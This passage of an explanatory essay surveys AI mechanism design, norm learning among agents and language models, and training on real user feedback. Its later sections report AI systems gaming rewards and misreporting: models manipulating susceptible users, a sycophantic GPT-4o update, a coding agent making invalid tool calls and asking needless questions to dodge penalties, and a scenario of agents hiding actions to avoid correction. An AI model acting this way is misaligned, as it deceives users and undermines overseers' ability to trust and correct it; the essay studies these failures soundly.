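Under strict equality, Omar, who contributes nothing, ends up with almost twice as much as Max, who contributes everything. In the experiments, contributions under this rule fell over time. The libertarian rule rewards contributing, but Lena stays far ahead because she starts with more. The liberal egalitarian rule favors Max at Lena's expense. She ends up with 9.4 coins, but would have had 10 if she had kept them all. In the experiments, richer players' contributions did not grow under this rule.

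To find a better mechanism, Koster and colleagues collected games between people and trained neural networks to contribute and vote as those people had. They then used reinforcement learning to adjust a mechanism so that it won as many of these virtual players' votes as possible. They tested this mechanism on new people, added the new games to the data, and repeated the process.

Like the liberal egalitarian rule, the learned mechanism compares what players put in with what they had. But it returns almost nothing to anyone who puts in less than about half of their coins. In the example, Omar would get close to nothing, and Lena and Nora would be near the threshold. The mechanism had no memory of earlier rounds, so the researchers could plot exactly how it divided the fund for any set of contributions.

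In the final tests, each group played ten rounds under the learned mechanism and ten under an alternative, then voted on which to use for a paid final stage. Each mechanism's chance of being chosen equalled its share of the votes, so nobody could gain by voting against their own preference.

| Rival | Votes for the learned mechanism |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
| Libertarian | 60.8% |
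| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| Mechanism trained with self-interested virtual players | 57.2% |
| Trained human referees | 63.3% |

All five majorities are statistically significant, but the one over the liberal egalitarian rule is small. When inequality was greatest and the other players had 2 or 4 coins, the learned mechanism got 47.4% of the vote against that rule, which is not reliably different from a tie.

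The referees were 61 former players who trained for about an hour and earned £2 per vote. Unlike the learned mechanism, they could take earlier rounds into account. But they gave poorer players too little credit for contributing a large part of what they had, and were more reluctant to punish the rich player for contributing little.

The fourth comparison shows what the human data contributed. The researchers trained another mechanism the same way, but with virtual players that learned only to maximise their own earnings. When endowments were unequal, this mechanism paid the three poorer players and neglected the rich one. In games with real people, the rich player soon stopped contributing, which left less for everyone, including the poorer players it favoured. When endowments were equal, the two mechanisms were about equally popular. Self-interested players were therefore an adequate model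 of people only when everyone started with the same amount.

Even with equal endowments, people were not perfectly rational players. *Deep mechanism design*, a later article on this work, explains that the libertarian rule would be ideal for rational players who knew the rules. It suggests that the learned mechanism won more votes by rewarding contributions more generously than the libertarian rule, presumably because this helped people discover sooner that contributing was worthwhile.

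### A fund that can run out

In the investment game, everyone gets new coins each round however badly the last one went. Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour in a common-pool resource problem*, removed this safety net. Four players depend on a pool that starts with 200 units. A mechanism hands out part of the pool, and each player keeps some of what they receive and returns the rest, which grows by 40%. If eₜ is the total handed out in a round and cₜ the total returned, the pool becomes

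Rₜ₊₁ = min(200, Rₜ − eₜ + 1.4cₜ).

Suppose the mechanism hands out 100 units from a full pool of 200. If the players return 80, these grow to 112, and the pool is full again. If they return 60, these grow to only 84, and the pool shrinks to 184. To keep the pool from shrinking, the players have to return at least 1/1.4 of what they receive, or about 71%.

The pool usually collapsed when it was divided equally, because players could take their share and leave others to refill it. When it was divided in proportion to what each player had returned in the previous round, a player who once returned nothing received nothing from then on, because they had nothing left to return. Under this rule, 60% of games lasted all 40 rounds, but none of those still had all four players taking part at the end.

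As before, the researchers trained a mechanism with clones of human players, but this time its objective was to maximize the total that players took home. With new people, this total was about 150% higher than under the proportional rule. Inequality was also much lower, with a Gini coefficient of just over 0.2 compared with nearly 0.4. The mechanism handed out more when the pool was full and often excluded players who returned little, but only briefly.

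It was less successful at keeping everyone in the game. It kept 65% of games going to the end, and all four players were still active in 55% of those, or about 36% of all games. A simple half-and-half mixture of the equal and proportional rules kept all four active in 30% of games, though the players took home far less.

Koster and colleagues then studied what the mechanism did and wrote a simpler rule that behaves similarly. Players preferred it to the original. People who have to live with a mechanism can more easily accept or challenge it if they understand its rule. *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026) extends the problem to networks in which each person is also a local pool and exchanges resources only with neighbours.

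### Language models as taxpayers and planners

*LLM Economist* (2025) poses the tax problem in text, with language models playing the taxpayers. Their profiles are drawn from US census statistics on income and demographics. One might be an entrepreneur who dislikes redistribution, and another a public servant who is content with moderate taxes. A language model also acts as the planner and adjusts the tax rates based on how the taxpayers fare. The researchers don't have to write a utility function for each taxpayer, and they can read the planner's proposals.

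The weak point is how the simulated taxpayers respond. Park and colleagues found that demographic details alone barely help a model predict what a particular person will answer. For tax policy, getting the elasticity wrong is enough to produce the wrong tax rate. If simulated taxpayers respond half as strongly as real ones, the planner in the earlier example would set a rate of 54.5% where 37.5% is best. More training would only bring the planner closer to 54.5%.

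### Somebody still has to choose W

All these methods need a welfare measure before they can start. Suppose one tax policy produces 100 coins with an equality of 0.5, and another produces 70 coins with an equality of 0.8. Multiplying coins by equality gives 50 for the first policy and 56 for the second, so the AI Economist would choose the second, while a designer that maximised income would choose the first. Zheng and colleagues present the freedom to choose any objective as an advantage, and it is one for a researcher who wants to compare objectives. But a claim that learned taxes are better than Saez's always means better by a particular measure, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) also points out.

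Koster and colleagues argue that votes relieve researchers of this burden, because the people affected decide what they prefer. This is an improvement, but majority support is also a welfare measure that somebody chose. It ignores how strongly people feel, and it depends on who can vote and what the alternatives are. Each of the three ways to split the rent loses to one of the others, so no split could win every vote. In the investment game, the researchers compared a family of standard rules in simulated elections and found that none of the others beat the liberal egalitarian rule, but such a rule may not exist in other settings.

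A majority can also vote for schemes that harm a minority. The researchers acknowledge this but argue that the danger was smaller in their game because the less advantaged players were the majority, as they usually are when the question is how to distribute wealth. For other questions, they suggest that a designer could add protection for minorities to the objective, much as constitutions limit what a majority may do. That is sensible, but it means choosing W again, since somebody has to decide which minorities to protect and how much.

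The rich player also had protection that many minorities lack. The other players needed this player's contributions, so a mechanism that neglected the rich player failed. By contrast, if two flatmates vote that the third should always clean the bathroom, the third has nothing comparable to withhold, and a mechanism trained only to win votes could adopt the proposal.

### When the policy becomes real

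In 1976, the economist Robert Lucas warned that past data may be a poor guide to a new policy, because people change their behaviour when the policy changes. This warning is known as the Lucas critique. For example, if the flatmates heat for 8 hours a day when they split the bill equally, they may not do so after they install meters.

Zheng and colleagues claim that the AI Economist "does not suffer from the Lucas critique" because its workers adapt to every tax. This answers the objection only inside the simulation, since real taxpayers can respond in ways that it leaves out, such as moving abroad, hiding income or voting the government out. Even in the human test, a small game with the same map, the blocking was unexpected. The paper models only rational behaviour, and Zheng and colleagues say that nobody should apply its conclusions to a real economy.

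Mechanisms trained on clones face the critique more directly, since the clones learned from people who played under other rules. To address this, both studies tested each mechanism on new people and used the new data for further training. In the shared-pool study, the clones predicted people's results under the new mechanism very closely, which is strong evidence for that game over 40 rounds. But the researchers also used clones to predict that games under the learned mechanism would last 271 rounds on average, far longer than anyone in the experiment had played. People who lived under a mechanism for years would have more time to find its weaknesses and much more reason to look for them.

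They would also have more ways to respond. In the investment game, a player can only choose how many coins to put in, and the pool game is designed to prevent players from communicating, voting or punishing one another. Koster and colleagues note that people outside the laboratory often manage shared resources by organising themselves. In the Democratic AI study, Koster and colleagues see their method as a way to develop proposals, with elected people deciding whether to carry them out. They do not recommend letting programs govern.

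Even the heating scheme has a gap of this kind. Once the flatmates have meters on their radiators, one of them can buy an electric heater and run it all evening, because they still split the electricity bill equally. The designer could prevent this by putting meters on the sockets too, but only if he anticipated that someone might use a heater.

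## Can agents acquire norms that nobody has written down?

A norm is a shared expectation that people uphold by showing approval and disapproval. In a shared flat, for example, no lease says that whoever finishes the milk buys the next carton, but the others will complain if someone doesn't. Their disapproval might also stop a flatmate from running an electric heater all evening, which a meter on the radiator won't do. A convention can survive without that pressure because anyone who departs from it loses out anyway, like a driver on the wrong side of the road.

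A group without norms or conventions may have to form its own, while a newcomer to an established group has to learn what the others already expect, usually without anyone explaining it.

### Four agents and two letters

The naming game is a standard model of how a group forms a convention. In each round, two randomly chosen agents each propose a name for something without knowing the other's choice. They gain points if the names match and lose points if they don't. Agents use their memories of recent rounds to choose their next name. No agent sees the whole group, and there is no reward for group-wide agreement.

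Suppose Ida, Jon, Kim and Leo can each propose Q or M. In their first meeting, they choose at random. After that, each proposes the letter their partners used most often in their last three meetings, or the more recent letter if there is a tie.

| Meeting | Pair | Proposals | Match | What they will propose next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ida and Jon | Q, M | No | Ida M, Jon Q |
| 2 | Kim and Leo | M, M | Yes | Kim M, Leo M |
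| 3 | Jon and Kim | Q, M | No | Jon M, Kim Q |
| 4 | Ida and Leo | M, M | Yes | Ida M, Leo M |
| 5 | Ida and Kim | M, Q | No | Ida M, Kim M |

After five meetings, all four propose M, and from then on they always match. If Kim and Leo had both happened to choose Q in the second meeting, the same pairings would have left three agents proposing Q, and Leo would have joined them after one more meeting. Changing partners spreads one choice through the group, but a separate group could settle on the other letter.

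### Language models that agree on a letter

Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, had groups of language models play this game. In most runs, 24 copies of one model chose among ten letters and remembered their last five meetings. Each player gained 100 points for a match and lost 50 for a mismatch. The prompt described a game with one partner and didn't mention a group.

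Groups of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Llama 3 and Llama 3.1 agreed on a letter by about the 15th round, while the older Llama 2 took longer. Groups of up to 200 copies of Llama 3 agreed in a similar number of rounds.

The groups chose some letters more often than others. When Llama 3 agents could use the whole alphabet, they settled on A, which each agent already preferred before its first meeting. More surprisingly, groups could favour a letter that their members did not prefer individually. The table covers games with only Q and M. Its last two columns come from a second experiment, in which the researchers took groups that had already agreed on one letter and added committed agents that always used the other.

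| Model | Agents that chose M in their first meeting | Groups that settled on M | Committed agents needed to overturn M | Committed agents needed to overturn Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 48.7% | 40 of 40 | 6 of 48 | 1 of 48 |
| Llama 3.1 | 50.8% | 40 of 40 | 10 of 24 | None |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 50.2% | 26 of 40 | 5 of 24 | 5 of 24 |
| Llama 2 | 50.1% | 36 of 40 | 16 of 24 | 11 of 24 |

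None of the first-meeting preferences differs significantly from 50%. To find out where the groups' preference came from, Ashery and colleagues looked at how Llama 3.1 responded to its memories. After a match it nearly always repeated its letter, and after a mismatch it nearly always switched to its partner's. These habits alone favour neither letter, because two agents that mismatch swap letters.

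The difference appeared in the third meeting. An agent that had tried M and then Q, and failed both times, went back to M in 85% of cases. An agent that had failed with Q and then M went back to Q in only 45%. Over the most common histories, agents chose M 56% of the time in that meeting. This made others more likely to match by choosing M, so its lead grew. A developer who tested only an agent's first choice would have missed this bias, so Ashery and colleagues recommend testing groups as well.

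The evidence for a collective bias is much weaker for Claude. A split at least as uneven as Claude's 26 to 14 would occur about 8% of the time if both letters were equally likely to win. When Llama 3 groups chose between F and J, F won 24 of 40 runs, which could also be chance. So the bias depends on the model and the letters.

The share of committed agents needed to overturn a convention also varied widely. A single committed agent among 48 was enough to move Llama 3 from Q to M, and Llama 3.1 groups abandoned Q without any committed agents. Overturning M in a Llama 2 group took 16 of 24 agents, or two-thirds of the group. According to Ashery and colleagues, laboratory experiments with people point to a threshold of about 25%. The Llama 3 figures come from only three runs, in which the agents had a shorter memory than in the other tests. But they suggest that someone might need to add very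 few committed agents to change a convention among software agents, particularly if the models already lean towards the new one.

These models are old, and newer ones may have different biases. The game also makes it unusually easy for norms to form, because every agent gains by doing what the others do. By contrast, a flatmate who never washes up saves time however many of the others do it, so they need some way to make him do his share.

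### Learning from what others punish

*A learning agent that acquires social norms from public sanctions* (Vinitsky, Köster and colleagues, 2021) studies groups that face this problem. A sanction is an act that shows approval or disapproval, such as honking at a bad driver. In one of the paper's games, 16 agents plant and eat red, green and blue berries. Each colour grows faster the more of the field it covers, so the group does best by concentrating on one. But planting takes time away from eating, and the agents prefer different colours. Half get twice as much reward from red berries as from the others, and half get twice as much from green.

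An agent takes on the colour of the berry it last planted and may turn grey when it eats, so others can see what it has been doing. It can also zap a nearby agent. One zap freezes the target for 25 steps. If a second zap follows soon afterwards, the target is removed for 25 steps and loses 10 points.

Whenever one agent has another in range, a public record stores what the first agent saw and whether it zapped. Every agent trains its own classifier on this record to predict what the group punishes. The training reduces the average of

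−z log Ψ(c) − (1 − z) log(1 − Ψ(c)),

where c is what the agent saw, Ψ(c) is the predicted probability of a zap, and z is 1 if the agent zapped and 0 if it didn't. If the classifier predicts a zap with 80% probability, for example, the error is 0.22 when one follows and 1.61 when none does.

An agent that zaps another receives a bonus α if its classifier gives a zap at least a 50% probability, and a penalty β otherwise. An agent that doesn't zap receives neither. In the main experiments, β was twice α. Agents therefore learn to punish the behaviour that the group punishes, and to avoid it themselves because being zapped lowers their reward.

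Over 20 runs, agents with the classifier concentrated more on one colour than ordinary reinforcement learners did, and the leading colour covered more than half of the field on average. They also earned more, even after subtracting the reward they lost from being zapped. In a second game, agents had to agree on which of two kinds of pollution to clean up so that apples would grow, and the classifier helped there too. The agents did not zap each other less in either game, so the improvement must have come from *whom* they zapped.

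Some groups settled on blue. If a few agents happen to plant blue early on and others zap those who don't, the classifiers learn this pattern and the bonus strengthens it. An agent that prefers red may then punish others for planting red. The group still benefits from growing a single colour, but a red or green field would have doubled the reward per berry for half of its members and left the other half no worse off.

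The method worked less well when agents learned only from sanctions they had seen themselves, as a flatmate usually must. Vinitsky and colleagues also had to stop training the classifier at some point. When they kept training it in the pollution game, returns rose and then fell. They aren't sure why, but one possibility is that once everyone stops committing an offence, the classifier gets no new examples of it being punished and may stop identifying it as an offence. Freezing the classifier avoids this, but it also prevents an agent from learning a new norm later.

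Nobody told these agents which colour to plant, but the designers did write the bonus for agreeing with the group. People seem to learn how to punish norm violations partly from each other. *Individuals adapt how they punish social norm violations through social observation* describes how people adjust their own punishments after watching others punish.

### How a pointless rule can help

An agent that has a reason to punish must still learn to notice violations, reach the offender and aim. In *Spurious normativity enhances learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents*, Köster, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2022) studied how agents learn these skills. The researchers chose the rules themselves, so they were testing how well a group learns to enforce and obey them.

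Eight agents at a time gather berries worth 4 points each. Pink berries are poisonous, but the poison takes 100 steps to act, after which further berries are worth only 1 point. This delay makes it hard for an agent to work out which berry caused the harm. Agents also have a punishing beam, which normally takes 20 points from the user and 35 from the target.

Köster and colleagues compared three versions of the game:

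- With no rules, agents had to discover the poison by themselves.
- With one useful rule, eating a pink berry marked the agent in a way that only others could see. Anyone who punished a marked agent gained 15 points instead of losing 20.
- With an extra pointless rule, eating a certain harmless berry also left a mark.

The useful rule raised the group's total reward, because punishment came soon after the mistake while the poison took effect much later. Adding the pointless rule raised the total further. This is surprising, since each justified punishment lowers the group's total by 20 points (15 gained and 35 lost), and agents who obey the pointless rule give up good food.

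Agents punish a marked offender in the same way whichever berry it ate, so a second forbidden berry helps by giving them more practice at punishing. Avoiding a particular berry is a separate skill, which they learn faster once others punish reliably. In an earlier version of the paper, *Silly rules enhance learning of compliance and enforcement behavior in artificial agents* (2021), groups first learned to stop punishing unmarked agents. Another earlier version, *Silly rules improve the capacity of agents to learn stable enforcement* (2020), found that the pointless rule helped in the middle stages of learning. This supports having such a rule while a group learns, but not necessarily keeping it afterwards.

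The identical marks also make the practice unusually easy to transfer. In a flat, an unwashed pan is nothing like a phone call at midnight, so someone who has learned to notice one may still miss the other.

### The language model as newcomer

Language models don't have to learn norms from scratch, because people have written about so many of them. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (2025) reports that models predict what people consider acceptable better than an individual person does. They are less accurate at predicting how norms differ between societies. *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (2026) reports that, across 16 societies, prompting in the local language recovered 69% of the missing variation for Claude Opus 4.6 but only 23% for GPT-5 and 22% for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

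General knowledge doesn't tell a model what one particular group expects. *Reading the Room* (Wynn, Satija and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can find this out, using 48 invented norms that were unlikely to appear in any training data. One was to replace the word "because" with "brimble". A small newcomer model, Gemma-3 4B, answered difficult exam questions alongside two other models that knew the norm. If the newcomer's message followed the norm, the others shared their reasoning, which made its answers more accurate. Otherwise they replied only "No response." In some rounds the newcomer only watched the others talk.

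The newcomer remembered the last ten debates, but its accuracy stayed below 30%, and even a version that used Claude Sonnet largely failed to follow the norms. Wynn and colleagues then added a step in which a model edited the newcomer's draft to fit the group. In one version of this step, the model imitated the other agents' messages directly. In others, it first wrote down a guess at the rule, in one case by comparing accepted messages with refused ones. The editing step helped a great deal, although success varied with the type of norm and the editing model.

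The researchers also gave individual group members habits that nobody enforced, such as always using a certain word. The newcomers that followed the norm best also copied the most habits. In one case the norm required a particular symbol, but the rule the model wrote down also required a triangle and the words "side" and "velmish".

This might have been sensible caution, since a newcomer that doesn't know which behaviour matters loses little by copying all of it when copying is easy. Wynn and colleagues therefore made copying harder by limiting the newcomer's messages to 200 words and giving the other agents habits that use many words, such as writing a sonnet before answering. Children copy fewer unnecessary actions when copying has a downside, but most of the models did not adjust in this way. With the strongest editing model, Gemma 4 31B, both accuracy and norm-following fell by more than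 half.

The newcomer in these tests was a small model and the group had only two other members, so a more capable newcomer or a larger group might produce different results. The two models that enforced the norm knew it from the start, so the experiment doesn't show whether models can work out what to punish.

The *LoSoNA* (2026) benchmark tests a more ordinary situation, in which a model joins a group chat and has to write the next message. Some prompts give no hint about norms, while others mention that the chat may contain a repeated local pattern. Comparing results from the two kinds of prompt can help distinguish a model that can't infer a norm from one that infers it only when given a hint.

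A model can also stick to a norm too firmly. *The Culture Within* (2026) trained models to resist false claims about a country's customs. Afterwards, the models tended to ignore genuine requests to depart from a custom, such as a host asking a guest to keep their shoes on. Gemma followed 83.7% of such requests before this training and 36.0% after it, while Qwen dropped from 84.1% to 21.0%. A third model, Llama, followed all such requests after 4,491 examples of them were added to the training data. That solves the problem for requests like these, but somebody had to notice it and write the examples.

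### A theory of appropriateness

*A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) puts this sensitivity to the situation at the centre of its account of social behaviour. What counts as appropriate depends on context, is often arbitrary, changes over time, and usually guides people without much deliberation. Approval and disapproval help to keep it in place. The paper distinguishes explicit norms, which people can state as rules, from implicit ones, such as how close to stand to someone in conversation. One person can't change what is appropriate among strangers, but shared history matters much more among friends, and two friends may start taking turns to pay for dinner.

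The theory treats human decisions as a kind of pattern completion, much as a language model continues a text. This gives language models an advantage over older programs. In a well-known example from 2016, the designer of a cleaning robot has to write a reward function that makes it throw away sweet wrappers but not phones. Leibo and colleagues point out that a language model has already learned the difference and can simply follow an instruction to behave like a human janitor. Further training with a narrow reward, such as a point for every euro off the rent, could still override what the model has learned.

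Leibo and colleagues also reject the idea that people who disagree must share some deeper goal that an AI system could discover and pursue. In their view, societies hold together because they have ways of settling conflicts between people who want different things. The flatmates, for example, may never agree on a fair rent, but they can still learn not to raise the subject at breakfast.

The results of Wynn and colleagues suggest that a newcomer needs more than pattern completion to learn a group's norms. By the theory's definition, these norms are the patterns that the group enforces. The models continued the group's patterns fluently but often failed to distinguish the ones it enforced from the ones it merely tolerated.

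Philosophers have asked whether similar accounts describe norms at all. *Normative Expectations in Human and Nonhuman Animals* discusses the psychologist Cecilia Heyes's view that compliance, enforcement and commentary are all normative behaviours. Female fruit flies copy each other's choice of mates, which can create local traditions, but it seems odd to say that the flies have norms. Adding enforcement may not be enough either, because "I do not like your behavior" is different from "Your behavior is inappropriate." The berry-planting agents of Vinitsky and colleagues comply and enforce, but nothing in their design represents the claim that a behaviour is inappropriate. This hardly matters for predicting whom they will zap. It matters more if a person wants to object that the norm is wrong, since an agent that knows only what the group punishes cannot assess the objection.

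A more practical worry is that machines may preserve old norms. *The seven troubles with norm-compliant robots* gives the example of a robot that learns from children's stories, which may contain ideas about parenting that were normal ten or twenty years ago. Learning from current sanctions would reduce this problem but would not remove it if the machine then joined in the sanctioning. Leibo and colleagues acknowledge that norms can stabilise bad behaviour.

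Suppose all three flatmates wash up straight after dinner because each of them once got a dirty look for leaving it until morning. Each would prefer to wait, but believes that the other two would mind. A household assistant that learned from the dirty looks would identify the norm correctly and might start sending reminders, which would make the norm even harder to abandon. The assistant could discover that nobody wants the norm only by asking each flatmate in private.

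## What happens when systems learn from real customers and markets?

A household assistant could also learn by sending its reminders and observing how the flatmates react. They might thank it, mute it or start eating out, and nobody would have to simulate them or write down their norms. Companies already train some products on the reactions of real users, and two prominent researchers want AI systems to learn mostly from the consequences of their actions.

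### Rating the recipe or tasting the cake

In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) argue that language models depend too heavily on "human prejudgement". An expert who rates a cake recipe after only reading it is prejudging it. Someone who eats the cake and reports how it tasted provides a "grounded" reward, which measures a consequence of the recipe. Both signals come from people, but the expert's rating limits what a program can learn, because the program gets no reward for a good recipe that the expert undervalues. People who compare records of other people's negotiations are in the same position as the expert, because they don't experience the consequences of the agreement.

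Many grounded signals can be measured without asking for anyone's opinion. Silver and Sutton list dozens, including exam results, energy consumption, profit, sales and likes. Because no single signal suits every user, they propose a reward function that adapts to the user's goal. A neural network would take the agent's interactions with the user and the world as input and output a single number as the reward. For the goal "improve my fitness", it might combine heart rate, hours of sleep and steps taken. The user would occasionally report how satisfied they are, and these reports would be used to adjust the network. As in the design of taxes, there are two nested loops. The agent learns to maximise the current reward in the inner loop, and the reward network changes in the outer loop to make the user more satisfied.

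Suppose the flatmates ask an assistant to help them get on, and its reward starts as the number of bills paid on time minus the number of complaints in the group chat. After a month of reminders, the bills are paid, but the chat is silent because everyone has muted it. The flatmates rate the month 2 out of 10, and the network stops rewarding silence. Silver and Sutton regard such corrections as a safety benefit. In their example, people's concern would lead to a change in a paperclip-making agent's reward long before the agent used up the Earth's resources. They add that perfect alignment is not guaranteed, and that people have fewer chances to step in when agents act on their own for long periods.

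Steven Byrnes (2025), in *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, agrees that agents of this kind are likely to come, but argues that the proposal doesn't solve the hardest part. Every signal on the list can rise for the wrong reason. An agent rewarded for the user's step count can strap their fitness tracker to a paint shaker, and one rewarded for exam results can bribe the examiner. Adding the user's satisfaction as a signal doesn't solve the problem, because the agent can pressure the user to report satisfaction. Adjusting the weights on a hundred signals doesn't help either if every possible combination rewards something dangerous.

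They disagree about whether people can correct a bad reward in time. Byrnes accepts that the usual routine of switching an agent off, changing its reward and retraining it works well for now. He expects it to fail once an agent can foresee the correction and plan around it, for example by hiding what it is doing. The paperclip example assumes that the agent does not interfere with people's signs of distress. Today's products show how well the routine works when the signal is a user's reaction, though they can't settle what much more capable agents would do.

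### What pressing Tab is worth

Cursor is a program for writing code. Its Tab model predicts the programmer's next edit and may show it as a suggestion, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Jain and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, explain the reward with a simplified version. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, showing the suggestion earns on average

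0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25.

A suggestion with a 60% chance of acceptance therefore earns 0.35 on average, while one with a 10% chance loses 0.15. The model does best by making a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%, and the designers can move that threshold by changing the two reward values. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the length of the suggestion and on further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

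To turn these rewards into training, Cursor uses the policy gradient,

∇J(θ) = E[ R(s, a) ∇ log π(a | s, θ) ].

Here s is the state of the user's code, a is what the model does, R is the reward, θ is the model's parameters, and J is the average reward. Accepting a suggestion makes the model more likely to offer similar ones in similar code, and rejecting it makes the model less likely to do so. The average must be taken over suggestions from the current version of the model, so Cursor needs new data after every update. It releases a new version, collects reactions and updates again every one and a half to two hours. The model handles over 400 million requests a day. Because users can dismiss a bad suggestion at a glance, this is about as close as a real-world system gets to the repeated play possible in a board game.

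Cursor reports that its new model made 21% fewer suggestions and that users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Users therefore accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and nearly all of the reduction was in suggestions they rejected.

Even this simple signal needs a rule for interpreting behaviour. In RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, an open-source version of the same idea, a suggestion counts as rejected if the user doesn't press Tab within 10 seconds, even if the user only stopped to answer the phone. Random errors like this average out over millions of requests, but systematic errors don't, such as those that arise when people approve of something that is bad for them.

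### Finding the users who are easiest to please

In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained language models on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users in settings such as therapy-like conversations and travel booking. Some of these users gave good ratings to harmful behaviour, such as encouraging a dangerous habit. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the models learned to recognise and manipulate them while behaving well with everyone else.

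The other 98% of users offer little protection if a model can tell which users are susceptible. Suppose manipulation raises the average rating by 0.3 among susceptible users and lowers it by 0.5 among the rest. Manipulating everyone would lower the overall average by 0.48. Manipulating only susceptible users would raise their average by 0.3 and leave the other ratings unchanged, so training favours targeting. Testers can easily miss this, because someone who reads 50 random conversations has a 36% chance of seeing no susceptible users.

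Williams and colleagues tried adding safety data to training and using another model to veto harmful responses. These measures helped in some cases, but in others the manipulation only became subtler. The users were simulated, so the experiment shows what such a reward encourages but doesn't measure how many real people would respond this way.

### An update that users liked

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. Three days later it began to withdraw the update. The new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains what the company thinks went wrong.

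OpenAI trains its chat models on a weighted mix of rewards for answers that are correct, helpful and safe, that follow the company's published guidelines, and that users like. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and newer data. OpenAI believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

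A hypothetical example shows how changing the weights can do this. A user asks at midnight whether to send his flatmates a furious message. Advising him to sleep on it scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on thumbs ratings, while telling him to send it scores 0.5 and 0.9.

| Weight on thumbs | "Sleep on it" | "Go ahead" |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.72 | 0.58 |
| 50% | 0.60 | 0.70 |

The better answer wins as long as thumbs ratings make up less than 37.5% of the total score. A model can learn to flatter people without anyone deciding that it should, even if each score accurately measures what it is meant to. However, OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment and gives no figures separating the effect of the thumbs ratings from that of the other changes.

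Before the release, the model did well on OpenAI's standard tests and in an A/B test, in which the company gave a small share of users the new version and compared their reactions with those of other users. None of the tests required for release measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it because users liked it, a decision it later called wrong.

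The A/B test was poorly suited to detecting that the model had learned to please people too much. It relied on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between responses and patterns of use, which are much the same reactions that the new reward had encouraged. A model with this fault will do well on such a test because users react favorably to being pleased.

OpenAI then said it would treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions and the metrics look good. It began adding tests for sycophancy to its release process and planned a trial phase for volunteers. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

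The episode is weaker evidence against Silver and Sutton's proposal than it may seem, because a user who gives a thumbs-up to advice usually hasn't followed it yet. He is rating the advice itself rather than its results. But the results of a midnight message may take weeks to appear and depend on three people's moods, and the user may never mention them to ChatGPT. Silver and Sutton suggest that the slowness of the real world could be a useful brake on how fast AI systems improve, but it also gives developers a strong reason to train on whatever signal arrives first.

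### Coding assistants that avoid failure

Software offers better evidence of consequences, since people either keep code in a project or remove it. Cursor also trains Composer, an agent for longer programming tasks, on real use. The reason, according to *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, 2026), is the usual difficulty with simulators: it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person using it.

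In each cycle, which takes about five hours, Cursor collects billions of tokens (pieces of text) from people's use of the current model and converts users' responses into rewards. It then updates the model, runs tests to check that nothing has become much worse, and releases the result. In an A/B test of Composer 1.5, the agent's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and responses were 10.3% faster. These gains are modest, and the company reports them without margins of error.

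Composer also learned to exploit two loopholes during training. It has to call tools for tasks such as reading a file. Cursor originally discarded examples with invalid calls, so the model learned to make an invalid call when it was likely to fail at a task. Suppose success scores 1, failure scores −1, and the model has a 30% chance of success. A real attempt then scores −0.4 on average, while an invalid call scores 0. Cursor closed this loophole by counting invalid calls as failures.

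The model also began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. This was harder to fix, since a question is sometimes the right response. Cursor noticed the rate of edits falling and changed the reward to stabilise it.

The Tab model's reward also gives a score of zero for doing nothing, which is useful there because a programmer who sees no suggestion just keeps typing. But someone who asks Composer to repair a program and gets another question still has a broken program. The zero score was therefore a loophole in Composer's reward, and the designers didn't learn this from users' reactions until the model's behaviour had changed.

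Jackson and colleagues argue that real users make cheating harder to get away with, because people who are trying to get something done notice when it isn't done, and that each attempt to cheat therefore serves as a bug report. This is plausible for programmers, who can run the code, but much less so for someone who has just been told that his anger is justified. Cursor will also get feedback less often as agents take on longer tasks, although each reaction will then be to a finished piece of work.

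### Pricing programs that stop competing

A shop can count its takings instead of asking whether its customers are happy. Profit is a consequence in Silver and Sutton's sense, and it is exact and quick to measure. But it measures the seller's gain, part of which may come at the customers' expense.

Suppose two petrol stations face each other across a road. Each can charge a high or a low price, and the table shows one station's daily profit in euros.

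| Its own price | Rival's price is high | Rival's price is low |
|---|---|---|
| High | 150 | 60 |
| Low | 180 | 100 |

On any single day, a station earns more by charging the low price, whatever its rival does. Competition should therefore lead both stations to charge the low price and earn 100 euros each. If one company owned both, it would keep both prices high and earn 150 euros at each.

Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, let programs learn in a richer version of this situation, with fifteen possible prices. The programs used Q-learning, a simple form of reinforcement learning. Each one kept a table of values Q(s, a), its estimate of the long-run profit from charging price a after seeing the previous round's prices s. After every round it updated one entry:

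Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) ].

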